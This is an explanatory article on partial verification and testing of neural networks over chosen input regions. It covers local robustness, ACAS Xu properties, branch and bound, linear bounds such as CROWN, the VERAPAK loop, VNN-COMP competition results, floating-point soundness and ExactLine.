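# Partial verification and directed testing of neural networks over chosen input regions

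## What it means to check a network on part of its input space

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained neural network behaves. The program that attempts the proof, called a verifier, works on a region, which is a set of inputs such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Testing, which is older and takes less computation, means running the network on individual inputs and looking at the outputs. For most networks of practical size, both methods cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Users therefore have to choose which inputs to check, and have to know what a result for those inputs implies about the others.

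### Networks, regions and properties

A network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. The inputs may be sensor readings or pixel brightnesses, and the outputs are often scores, one for each class or action. The network computes its outputs in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive when it returns zero.

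The verification question concerns such a function f, a region X and a property ψ, which is a condition on the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

or in words: does the property hold for the network's output at every input in the region? In practice verifiers look for the opposite, an x in X at which ψ(f(x)) fails. Such an input is a counterexample. Many tools report "SAT" when they find one and "UNSAT" when they have shown that none exists, so "UNSAT" is the good news.

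Common regions include boxes, balls and polytopes. A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit. A ball contains every point within distance ε of a chosen data point x₀. The ball is a box if distance means the largest absolute change in any single input, and a diamond if it means the sum of the absolute changes. A polytope is a bounded set defined by linear inequalities, which may involve several inputs at once, for example "the first speed is at least the second".

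Properties are harder to specify. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need a network. Verifiers therefore work with conditions that people can state. The most common is local robustness, which requires the network to give every input in a ball around x₀ the same class as x₀. Some definitions, including Vorobyov and Ilyushin's, also require that class to be correct. Without that requirement, a network that mistakes a handwritten 7 for a 1 throughout the ball counts as robust there.

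Input-output rules, the other large family, have the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output must satisfy this condition". Bollig also lists fairness (a loan decision does not change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity changes) and equivalence (a small network picks the same class as a larger one throughout a region).

### Two running examples

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, the "ownship", whether to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10, and competitions between verifiers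 still use them.

Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. A typical rule, φ5, requires the network to advise "strong right" when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of angle and speed.

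MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and returns ten scores. MNIST has no rulebook like the one for aircraft, and the property usually checked is local robustness around images from the collection.

Local robustness is also a meaningful property for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested five radii around each of five input points on one of the networks. For one input point, their verifier found counterexamples at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025 and 0.01, so the largest safe radius there lies between 0.025 and 0.05. For another, it proved robustness at all five radii, taking 6 seconds for the smallest ball and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for the largest. The slower proof is more useful because a proof for a region also covers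 every part of that region. Counterexamples remain valid in any larger region that contains the one where they were found.

### Verified, violated or undecided

A verifier's run on a region can end in three ways. The region is verified if the verifier proves the property for every input in it, and violated if the verifier finds a counterexample. It is undecided if the verifier runs out of time or memory, or if its calculations are too coarse to prove or disprove the property.

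*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that awards verifiers 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for "unknown", and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. The leading tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each instance consists of one network, one region with its property, and one time limit. Many of the regions are small, and the number of instances decided does not show what share of any network's input space the tool has covered.

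A verifier is sound if it never calls a region verified when the region contains a violation, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. PyRAT's developers claim both properties for their tool on ReLU networks, in an entry reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Completeness is possible in principle for every ReLU network. Bollig shows how to translate the network and its property into linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can determine whether any statement is true. Many fast verifiers are incomplete. They rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from limits on the input, and answer "unknown" when the limits are too loose.

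A program that implements a sound method can still be unsound. Katz and colleagues prove their method sound, but say that their implementation calculates with rounded numbers and that their safeguards against rounding error do not restore the guarantee. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or as lacking a counterexample.

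Claims of violation are easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. When tools disagree, the organisers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the region, within a numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same instance. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the region.

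### A test, a failed search and a proof

An example from Bollig shows the difference between running a network and proving something about it. One network, with two inputs and three ReLUs, outputs exactly the larger input. Another has the same layout but less tidy weights, and maps (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79. Someone who saw only these three tests might conclude that the second network computes the maximum with a small error.

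The weights show that the network is wrong for every pair of negative inputs. Its output is 0.07 plus a sum of ReLU values, each multiplied by a positive weight. ReLU values are never negative, so the output never falls below 0.07. For example, it returns 0.07 for (−5, −5). This argument proves that the network fails throughout a region of infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

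A test shows how a network behaves only on the input tested. Developers had checked an earlier version of the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for the networks, whose inputs vary continuously, so a network can give a faulty advisory at an input between any two tested ones.

A falsifier does better than blind testing because it searches for counterexamples, often by following the network's gradients towards bad outputs. A counterexample it finds is as good as a verifier's, but a failed search proves nothing. The tool SobolBox shows how easily users could mistake a failed search for a proof. It spreads sample points evenly over the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "unsat" if those satisfy the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since the true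 extremes may lie beyond the ones the search reached. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, contains planted counterexamples that standard gradient searches tend to miss, in order to catch tools that treat a failed search as a proof.

### Why the whole space is out of reach

The simplest way to cover an entire input space is to divide each input's range into slices and check the resulting cells one at a time. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so ten slices per input give 100,000 cells. That number is manageable, although each cell still needs a proof, because testing its centre does not guarantee how the network behaves at its edges. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten slices per pixel give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. A computer checking a billion cells a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

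Proofs on small balls around data points cover almost none of the input space. In MNIST's 784-dimensional unit cube, a ball that lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 is a box 0.2 wide in every dimension, provided its center is at least 0.1 from every face. The box fills 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, whereas in five dimensions it would fill one part in 3,125. Real digits have many pure black pixels, where the box can extend in only one direction, so their boxes are even smaller. Proofs for such boxes around all 70,000 images would cover less than 10⁻⁵⁴² of the cube.

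Nearly all of the cube consists of visual noise that no scanner would produce, so the uncovered volume overstates the practical gap. A verifier can also sometimes prove a property on a very large region at once, instead of going cell by cell. The main limit is then the number of ways the network's ReLUs can switch on and off.

That limit has a precise form. Deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short hint lets a computer confirm a "yes" quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning a standard NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes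 1 − x. A clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which equals 1 if at least one alternative is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the clauses. Asking whether its output can reach the number of clauses is then the same as solving the puzzle, provided the inputs really are 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the device meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values, and they repaired it. They also corrected the other half of the proof by using a better hint, which specifies which ReLUs are active. Once that pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a counterexample that fits the pattern or show that none exists. The difficulty is the number of patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up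 to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving the absence of counterexamples is just as intractable for such small networks, on any region that has an interior, however small. Verification can be even harder for networks that calculate with low-precision numbers, as many deployed ones do. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that places verification of these networks among problems thought to be harder than anything in NP.

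Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no complete verifier can be fast on every network and region, though it may still be fast on many. In a small region, most ReLUs usually stay in one state because their input sums cannot change sign there, so the verifier has far fewer patterns of ReLU states to consider. This is a large part of why verifiers work better on small regions.

Even if a computer could check local robustness at every point of the MNIST cube, any image classifier that uses more than one class would fail. The class has to change somewhere on a straight line from an image it classifies as 3 to an image it classifies as 8, and almost identical inputs on either side of that change get different classes. The person checking the classifier therefore has to choose where robustness should hold, and usually chooses the images in the dataset.

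### Three senses of "partial"

People use "partial" for three different shortcomings of a verification result, and the ACAS Xu study of 2017 has all of them.

Of the ten properties, only φ7 covers the full range of all five inputs. The box for φ5 fills about six billionths of that space, and the largest region among the other nine properties, that of φ8, fills about a tenth of one percent. Checking only part of the space is normal. The proposal for cersyve, a competition benchmark that checks entire state spaces, describes it as an exception, since most other benchmarks use small sets around data points or some other part of the space.

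The study also examined only some properties. Verifying φ5 shows that one network advises "strong right" in one kind of encounter, but not that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. A badly chosen property can also flag harmless behaviour as a violation. The verifier found φ2 violated in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the property had not taken into account. The counterexample to φ8, by contrast, exposed a real disagreement with the original lookup table.

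Finally, the verifier proved φ1 for 41 of the 45 networks but ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on φ7, the only property that covered the whole input space. Even after days of computing, an undecided region has no more guarantee than one that nobody has examined. However, many verifiers split a difficult region into smaller parts, and they may already have proved the property on most of them when time runs out. The competition's scoring gives no credit for this and counts the whole region as "unknown".

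## Splitting a region until each part is decided

A verifier that cannot decide a whole region at once can split it and try each part separately. This helps because most verifiers' calculations become more accurate as the region shrinks. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound, and the leading verifiers all use some version of it.

### Bounds and cuts in a network with one input

Bound propagation, which carries the limits on the inputs forward through the layers, proves a property for a whole region if every output within the final limits satisfies it. A small function shows where this goes wrong:

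f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

Let x range from 0 to 1, and let the property be f(x) > 0. The function f rises from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and then stays at 0.6, so the property holds everywhere.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, treats each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the lower limit for f is 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 and the upper limit is 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1. These limits are correct, but they allow both positive and negative outputs, so they leave the region undecided. They are loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. For f to reach −0.4, ReLU(x) would have to be 0 while ReLU(x − 0.5) was 0.5, which would require x to be 0 and 1 at once.

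Now we cut the range at 0.5. In the left half, ReLU(x − 0.5) is always 0, so f lies between 0.1 and 0.6. In the right half, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5, so f is again at least 0.1. The property holds in both halves, so it holds in the whole region.

The position of the cut affects how many ranges the verifier must examine. With a cut at 0.4, the lower limit is 0.1 on the left but only 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 on the right, which is not enough because the property requires f to be above 0. A further cut at 0.7 finishes the proof, with a lower limit of 0.3 on both new parts, but the verifier has then examined five ranges instead of three. In a large network, poor cuts can increase the running time from seconds to days.

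For some questions, splitting never ends, however well the verifier chooses which part to split. Suppose the property is f(x) > 0.3, which fails up to x = 0.2 and holds above it. A single counterexample, such as x = 0, shows that the property does not hold on the whole region. Finding exactly where it fails takes further splitting, and repeated halving never produces a cut at 0.2, so one part always straddles that point, though it gets smaller with every round.

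### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of the error in interval arithmetic by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum z that enters a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. A ReLU whose sum cannot change sign needs no such lines, because it simply equals z or 0.

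In the example, ReLU(x) equals x throughout the region. For ReLU(x − 0.5), the sum ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the upper line works out as 0.5x. Since f subtracts this term,

f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1

which is never below 0.1. Linear bounds prove the property on the whole region without a single cut.

The verifier can adjust the slope α to lower the upper limit on f, which is x − α(x − 0.5) + 0.1. With α = 0 the limit can reach 1.1, the same as with interval arithmetic, but with α = 1 it is 0.6 everywhere, the true maximum. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won the recent competitions, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors.

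Even the best lines leave some error at each uncertain ReLU, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer, so verifying larger networks still requires splitting the region.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Halving the range of every input produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. A verifier could instead halve the range of one pixel at a time, but this would hardly tighten the limits on the output, because a single pixel usually has little influence on it.

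Verifiers for image networks usually split on the state of a ReLU instead. One branch assumes that the ReLU's sum z is at least 0, and the other that it is at most 0. Within each branch the ReLU is linear, so it adds no error. In the one-input example, splitting on ReLU(x − 0.5) cuts the range at 0.5. In the first layer of an image network, z is a weighted sum of many pixels, so the split cuts the input region diagonally, along a boundary that depends on all of those pixels.

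The number of branches can still double with each uncertain ReLU, but one split may fix the states of other ReLUs. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, linear programming can decide the remaining problem, so the method is complete.

The verifier also has to use the assumption that defines a branch. Take the branch in which ReLU(x − 0.5) is inactive. There f equals x + 0.1, which reaches 1.1 if x can still go up to 1, although the branch only contains values up to 0.5. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a correction for this. On the branch, 0.5 − x is never negative, so adding a positive multiple of it still gives a valid upper limit:

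f(x) ≤ x + 0.1 + β(0.5 − x)

With β = 1 the limit falls to 0.6. The correction is cheap enough for a graphics processor to handle many branches in parallel.

In the entries that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers say it splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger ReLU networks. CORA splits on both at the same time.

### The VERAPAK loop

VERAPAK, a framework from Utah State University, separates splitting from proving so that users can plug in different verifiers and falsifiers. The design goes back to a master's thesis by Smith (2020), *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*. Smith expected inputs that fool a network to be common and widely spread, so quick attacks on each part of a region should settle many parts before the slow verifier has to run. The attacks would also supply varied counterexamples for retraining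 the network.

Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, describe the current loop:

1. VERAPAK takes a box from a queue of undecided boxes. At the start, the queue holds only the original region.
2. If VERAPAK already knows a counterexample inside the box, the partitioning engine cuts the box up so that the counterexample lies in one smaller part. That part goes to the verifier and the others return to the queue.
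3. If VERAPAK knows of no counterexample there, the whole box goes to the verifier. A box that the verifier classifies as safe or unsafe needs no further work.
4. If the verifier answers "unknown", or the box is too large for its memory, the partitioning engine cuts the box up. The falsifier proposes suspicious inputs in the new boxes, VERAPAK runs the network on them to see which are real counterexamples, and the boxes join the queue.
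5. The loop ends when the queue is empty or time runs out.

The partitioning engine usually cuts the widest input first. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with a box in which x runs from 0 to 10 and y from 0 to 8. Cutting x into four gives strips 2.5 wide. Cutting each strip into four along y then gives 16 boxes, each 2.5 by 2.

Cutting M inputs into d pieces each produces dᴹ new boxes. With d = 4, five inputs produce 1,024 boxes and ten produce more than a million, so VERAPAK lets the user limit how many inputs it cuts at a time. The widest-first rule gives little guidance for images, because every pixel in a ball around an image has the same range before any cuts. Smith's thesis tests other rankings, based on estimates of how much each input contributes to the classification.

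VERAPAK can only be as reliable as the tools users plug into it, and Davis and colleagues list requirements for them. The verifier must be sound, and it may label a box unsafe only if every input in it fails or the verifier can supply a valid counterexample from inside the box. The falsifier must propose only points inside the box and stop after a limited number.

Some boxes labeled "unsafe" may contain only one known failure, so a user who adds up the volumes of all the unsafe boxes may greatly overestimate how often the network fails.

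### Proving that the loop ends

An error in the partitioning engine could invalidate everything else. If the engine dropped a box, VERAPAK would report a region as safe without having checked all of it. If the engine kept subdividing a box on a decision boundary, such as the part around 0.2 in the earlier example, the loop might never end.

Davis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine in Dafny, a programming language in which programmers state what a procedure must achieve and an automated solver checks that it does. They proved that the engine always produces exactly dᴹ boxes, that these boxes lie inside the original box and overlap at most along their edges, and that their volumes add up to that of the original box.

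Proving that the loop ends took an extra step. Dafny's real numbers have unlimited precision, so a box can in theory be divided forever. A computer's numbers cannot: the smallest positive number in standard single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. A side of width W therefore allows at most

K = ⌈log_d(W / 2⁻¹⁴⁹)⌉

successive cuts into d pieces, and a box with N inputs allows at most N × K. The Dafny model gives the original region this number as a budget, and each new box gets a smaller budget than the box it came from. Even if the verifier and the falsifier fail every time, the budgets eventually run out.

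That guarantee is weak in practice. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and each cut halves a box, K is 149. The budget then allows up to 745 successive cuts for ACAS Xu and 116,816 for MNIST, and a tree of boxes that deep is far too large for any computer to process. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a verdict on every box, because a box may still be undecided when its budget runs out.

The proof applies to the Dafny model. VERAPAK itself is a Python program that calculates with rounded numbers and sorts with an outside library, which the proof assumes is correct. To check the Python code, Davis and colleagues generated 100,000 varied boxes, tested whether the results had the properties proved in Dafny, and found no violations.

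Their tests allow for rounding errors, however, so they could miss very narrow gaps between boxes. For example, if the published pseudocode is run in double precision to cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten slices, the sixth slice ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it, but neither the Dafny proof nor the tests rule out wider ones.

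### An early attempt to learn where to split

VERAPAK chooses its cuts by a fixed rule. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues had tried to learn a better rule in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which introduced the verifier Charon. Charon first searched a box for a counterexample. If it found none, a learned policy chose how precise a form of bound propagation to use, and where to cut the box if the proof failed. The researchers trained the policy on sample problems to find settings that solved them quickly. Charon outperformed three leading tools of the time, including Reluplex, the verifier first used on ACAS Xu.

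Charon also handled boxes on a boundary differently: it could stop and report an input that came within a small distance δ of violating the property. This prevents endless splitting, because in a small enough box either the limits prove the property or some input comes within δ of violating it. However, a reported "violation" may not be a real one. VERAPAK runs the network on every candidate and reports only real counterexamples, but it may leave some boxes undecided.

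### What an unfinished run establishes

If a run stops early, the boxes already proved and the counterexamples already found remain valid. With input splitting, the user can list the verified boxes, add up their volumes, and continue later with the boxes still in the queue. Some methods are designed for early stopping and start with the parts of the region where inputs are most likely to fall.

An unfinished run also proves a weaker property for the whole region, because the lowest of the parts' lower limits holds everywhere in it. In the one-input example, a run that stops after the cut at 0.4 has lower limits of 0.1 and 0. This proves f(x) ≥ 0 but not f(x) > 0. For a classifier, the same reasoning can give a limit on how far a wrong class's score could exceed the right one's.

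Partial results are harder to use after neuron splitting. The proofs are just as valid, but each covers an irregular shape defined by the states of units inside the network. A user cannot easily tell whether a given image lies in a verified part without running the network and checking those states, and the volume of such a shape is hard to calculate.

### Results from VNN-COMP

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows how far verifiers get within short time limits. In 2025, seven tools took part, on 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended one. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, which left 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance. Tools earned no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others scored proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as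 much as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It decided 2,575 of the 2,699 instances, or 95%. That figure is flattering, because 40% of the instances came from safeNLP, a set of sentence-classification problems with only 30 inputs and a small network.

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July, with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points. The table shows the share of instances it decided in some of the benchmarks, with figures from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

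| Benchmark | Network inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

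The two years are not strictly comparable, because the instances in several benchmarks changed. The percentages also depend on how the proposers selected the instances. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, they removed regions that simple linear bounds could verify. The size of the region can matter more than the size of the network. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, far more than most of the other networks, but in some of its instances only a single pixel can vary.

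SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that entered in 2026, does not split regions, so its results give an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither decides the instance. It decided 1,551 instances, fewer than half of α,β-CROWN's total. On ACAS Xu it produced 54 proofs, compared with 139 for the tools that solved the whole benchmark. On a malware-detection benchmark, though, it decided 149 of 150 instances.

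Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 instances, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Allowing more time does not decide every problem. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The networks had been specially trained to be provably robust, but 2,994 problems (5%) remained undecided, and for one network the share was 14%.

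A high score can also be hard to interpret. In 2026 ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. No other tool contradicted ACT, but its answer has little independent support for at least some of the 77 instances that α,β-CROWN did not prove. On two other benchmarks, the organisers recorded ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

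### Clip-and-Verify

In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added a technique called Clip-and-Verify, which uses each linear bound to discard the inputs where it already proves the property. Suppose the property for the one-input function is again f(x) > 0.3. The linear bound 0.5x + 0.1 is too low to prove this for the whole range, but it is above 0.3 wherever x is greater than 0.4, so the verifier can discard that part. On the remaining range, from 0 to 0.4, ReLU(x − 0.5) is always 0 and f is exactly x + 0.1, so the verifier can also discard everything above 0.2. This leaves exactly the inputs for which the property fails, a set that repeated halving could never isolate.

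The developers reported that clipping reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system. *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website Wizwand, shows a smaller reduction in running time on stability problems from the competition. The most thorough form of clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced running time by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds. α,β-CROWN verified the same 40 properties with or without clipping.

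The extra work does not always save time. For networks that predict quantities inside computer systems, Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* lists 1,581 seconds without clipping and 2,846 seconds with the thorough form, even though the thorough form halved the number of subproblems. A form of clipping that needs less computation took 1,166 seconds. Again, all versions verified the same number of properties.

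### When a proof does not hold for the running network

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. The running network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, neighbouring numbers around 10⁸ are 8 apart, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same terms in different orders.

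In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they always contain whatever the deployed network computes. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even for verifiers that use interval arithmetic and round every limit outwards. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested.

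The sum above can be used for such a trick. Suppose a network adds 1 − s to one of its scores, where s = (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the score unchanged, and a verifier can correctly prove that the network is robust. On a machine that adds from left to right in single precision, it raises the score by 1, which may be enough to change the winning class.

Someone has to insert a construction like this deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when an output is very close to violating the property. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found such cases, where a counterexample violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two rankings, one with an exact check and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

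The exact and tolerant checks sometimes gave very different results. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under the exact check, with 190 accepted proofs, but last under the tolerant check, which counted 19 of those proofs as wrong. All 50 SoundnessBench instances that year contained planted counterexamples, so any proof was probably a mistake. The exact check still accepted 18 proofs from CORA and 12 from NeuralSAT, all of which the tolerant check rejected.

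In 2026, the organisers fixed the software version used to replay counterexamples. They allow the output to miss the required value by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the results reproducible but do not settle which tool is right in such close cases.

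Developers can protect a proof against rounding in several ways:

- **Rounding outwards.** The verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so that its own rounding errors cannot produce a false proof. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. This does not cover rounding in the deployed network.
- **Proving a margin.** In the one-input example, the verifier shows that f is at least 0.1, so f stays positive as long as the deployed network's total rounding error is below 0.1. Someone still has to establish a limit on that error.
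- **Verifying the deployed arithmetic.** The verifier can model the exact precision and order of operations on the target machine. The proof then applies only to that configuration, and Szász and colleagues argue that this kind of verification takes much more computation.

Mistakes in the verifier's own code need different safeguards. One is to compare its calculations with actual runs of the network, as ACT does. If a sampled run produces a value outside the computed limits, there must be an error somewhere. Another safeguard is to have the verifier output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Davis and colleagues point to such a checker for the verifier Marabou, and the checker has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output their proofs.

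## Restricting inputs to lines, planes and realistic changes

A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its ReLUs changes state. Its input space therefore divides into pieces, each with its own linear function. The network would be easy to verify if all the pieces could be listed, but there are usually too many. Inputs restricted to a line or plane cross far fewer pieces, and a program can often find them all.

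In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) tried to list the pieces of small networks without restricting the directions. Their program goes through the ReLUs one at a time and asks a solver which states are still possible. Most of the networks had ten to a hundred times fewer pieces than a known theoretical limit, but the number still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. For a network with seven inputs and about 24 ReLUs, listing and checking the pieces took 244 seconds, while a standard solver reached the same answer in 0.05 seconds. On a network that detects obstacles in images of 7 by 7 pixels, their program finished in 1,406 seconds, while the standard solver had not finished after 10,000.

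The pieces also differed greatly in size. In some networks, a few pieces contained almost 70% of 10,000 random inputs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest proving the property on such pieces first, which would give a partial result for the most common inputs.

### ExactLine: following a line through the network

ExactLine, a method that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) introduced in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, lists the pieces that a straight line segment crosses. Along a segment from Q to R, the sum z that enters a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate. If it is z_Q at one end and z_R at the other, it reaches zero at the fraction

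α = z_Q / (z_Q − z_R)

of the way along. If α lies between 0 and 1, the ReLU changes state there, and ExactLine adds a breakpoint. Between two neighbouring breakpoints the layer's output is again a straight segment, so ExactLine can treat each of these segments in the same way at the next layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that assesses loan applicants. From a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) it computes

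score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

Suppose an applicant is 20, earns $30,000, and expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. The sum for the score rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The sum for the premium falls from 4 to −2, so it crosses zero two thirds of the way along.

| Age | Income | Score | Premium |
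|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

These four rows describe the network's output at every moment of the ten years, because the output changes linearly from each row to the next. To prove that the premium never exceeds 4, we only need to check the rows. The same method works for any property that requires several linear inequalities to hold together. ExactLine would immediately find the useful cut at 0.5 for the one-input function in the previous section.

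A layer with d ReLUs can add at most d breakpoints to each segment, so a network with l such layers has at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces along the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur write this limit as O(dˡ). For a fixed number of layers, the limit is polynomial in their width, but it grows exponentially with depth. It holds only if the layers are piecewise linear, such as ReLU or max pooling, which passes on the largest value in a small window. For an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 ReLUs, the limit is 51⁶, or about 18 billion pieces, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns for the whole space.

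In practice, lines cross far fewer pieces than that. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from a black image to test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The lines averaged 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces on three networks. ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, though it took over an hour on some very large image networks, mostly because of max pooling. It uses floating-point arithmetic, so the breakpoints can be slightly out of place.

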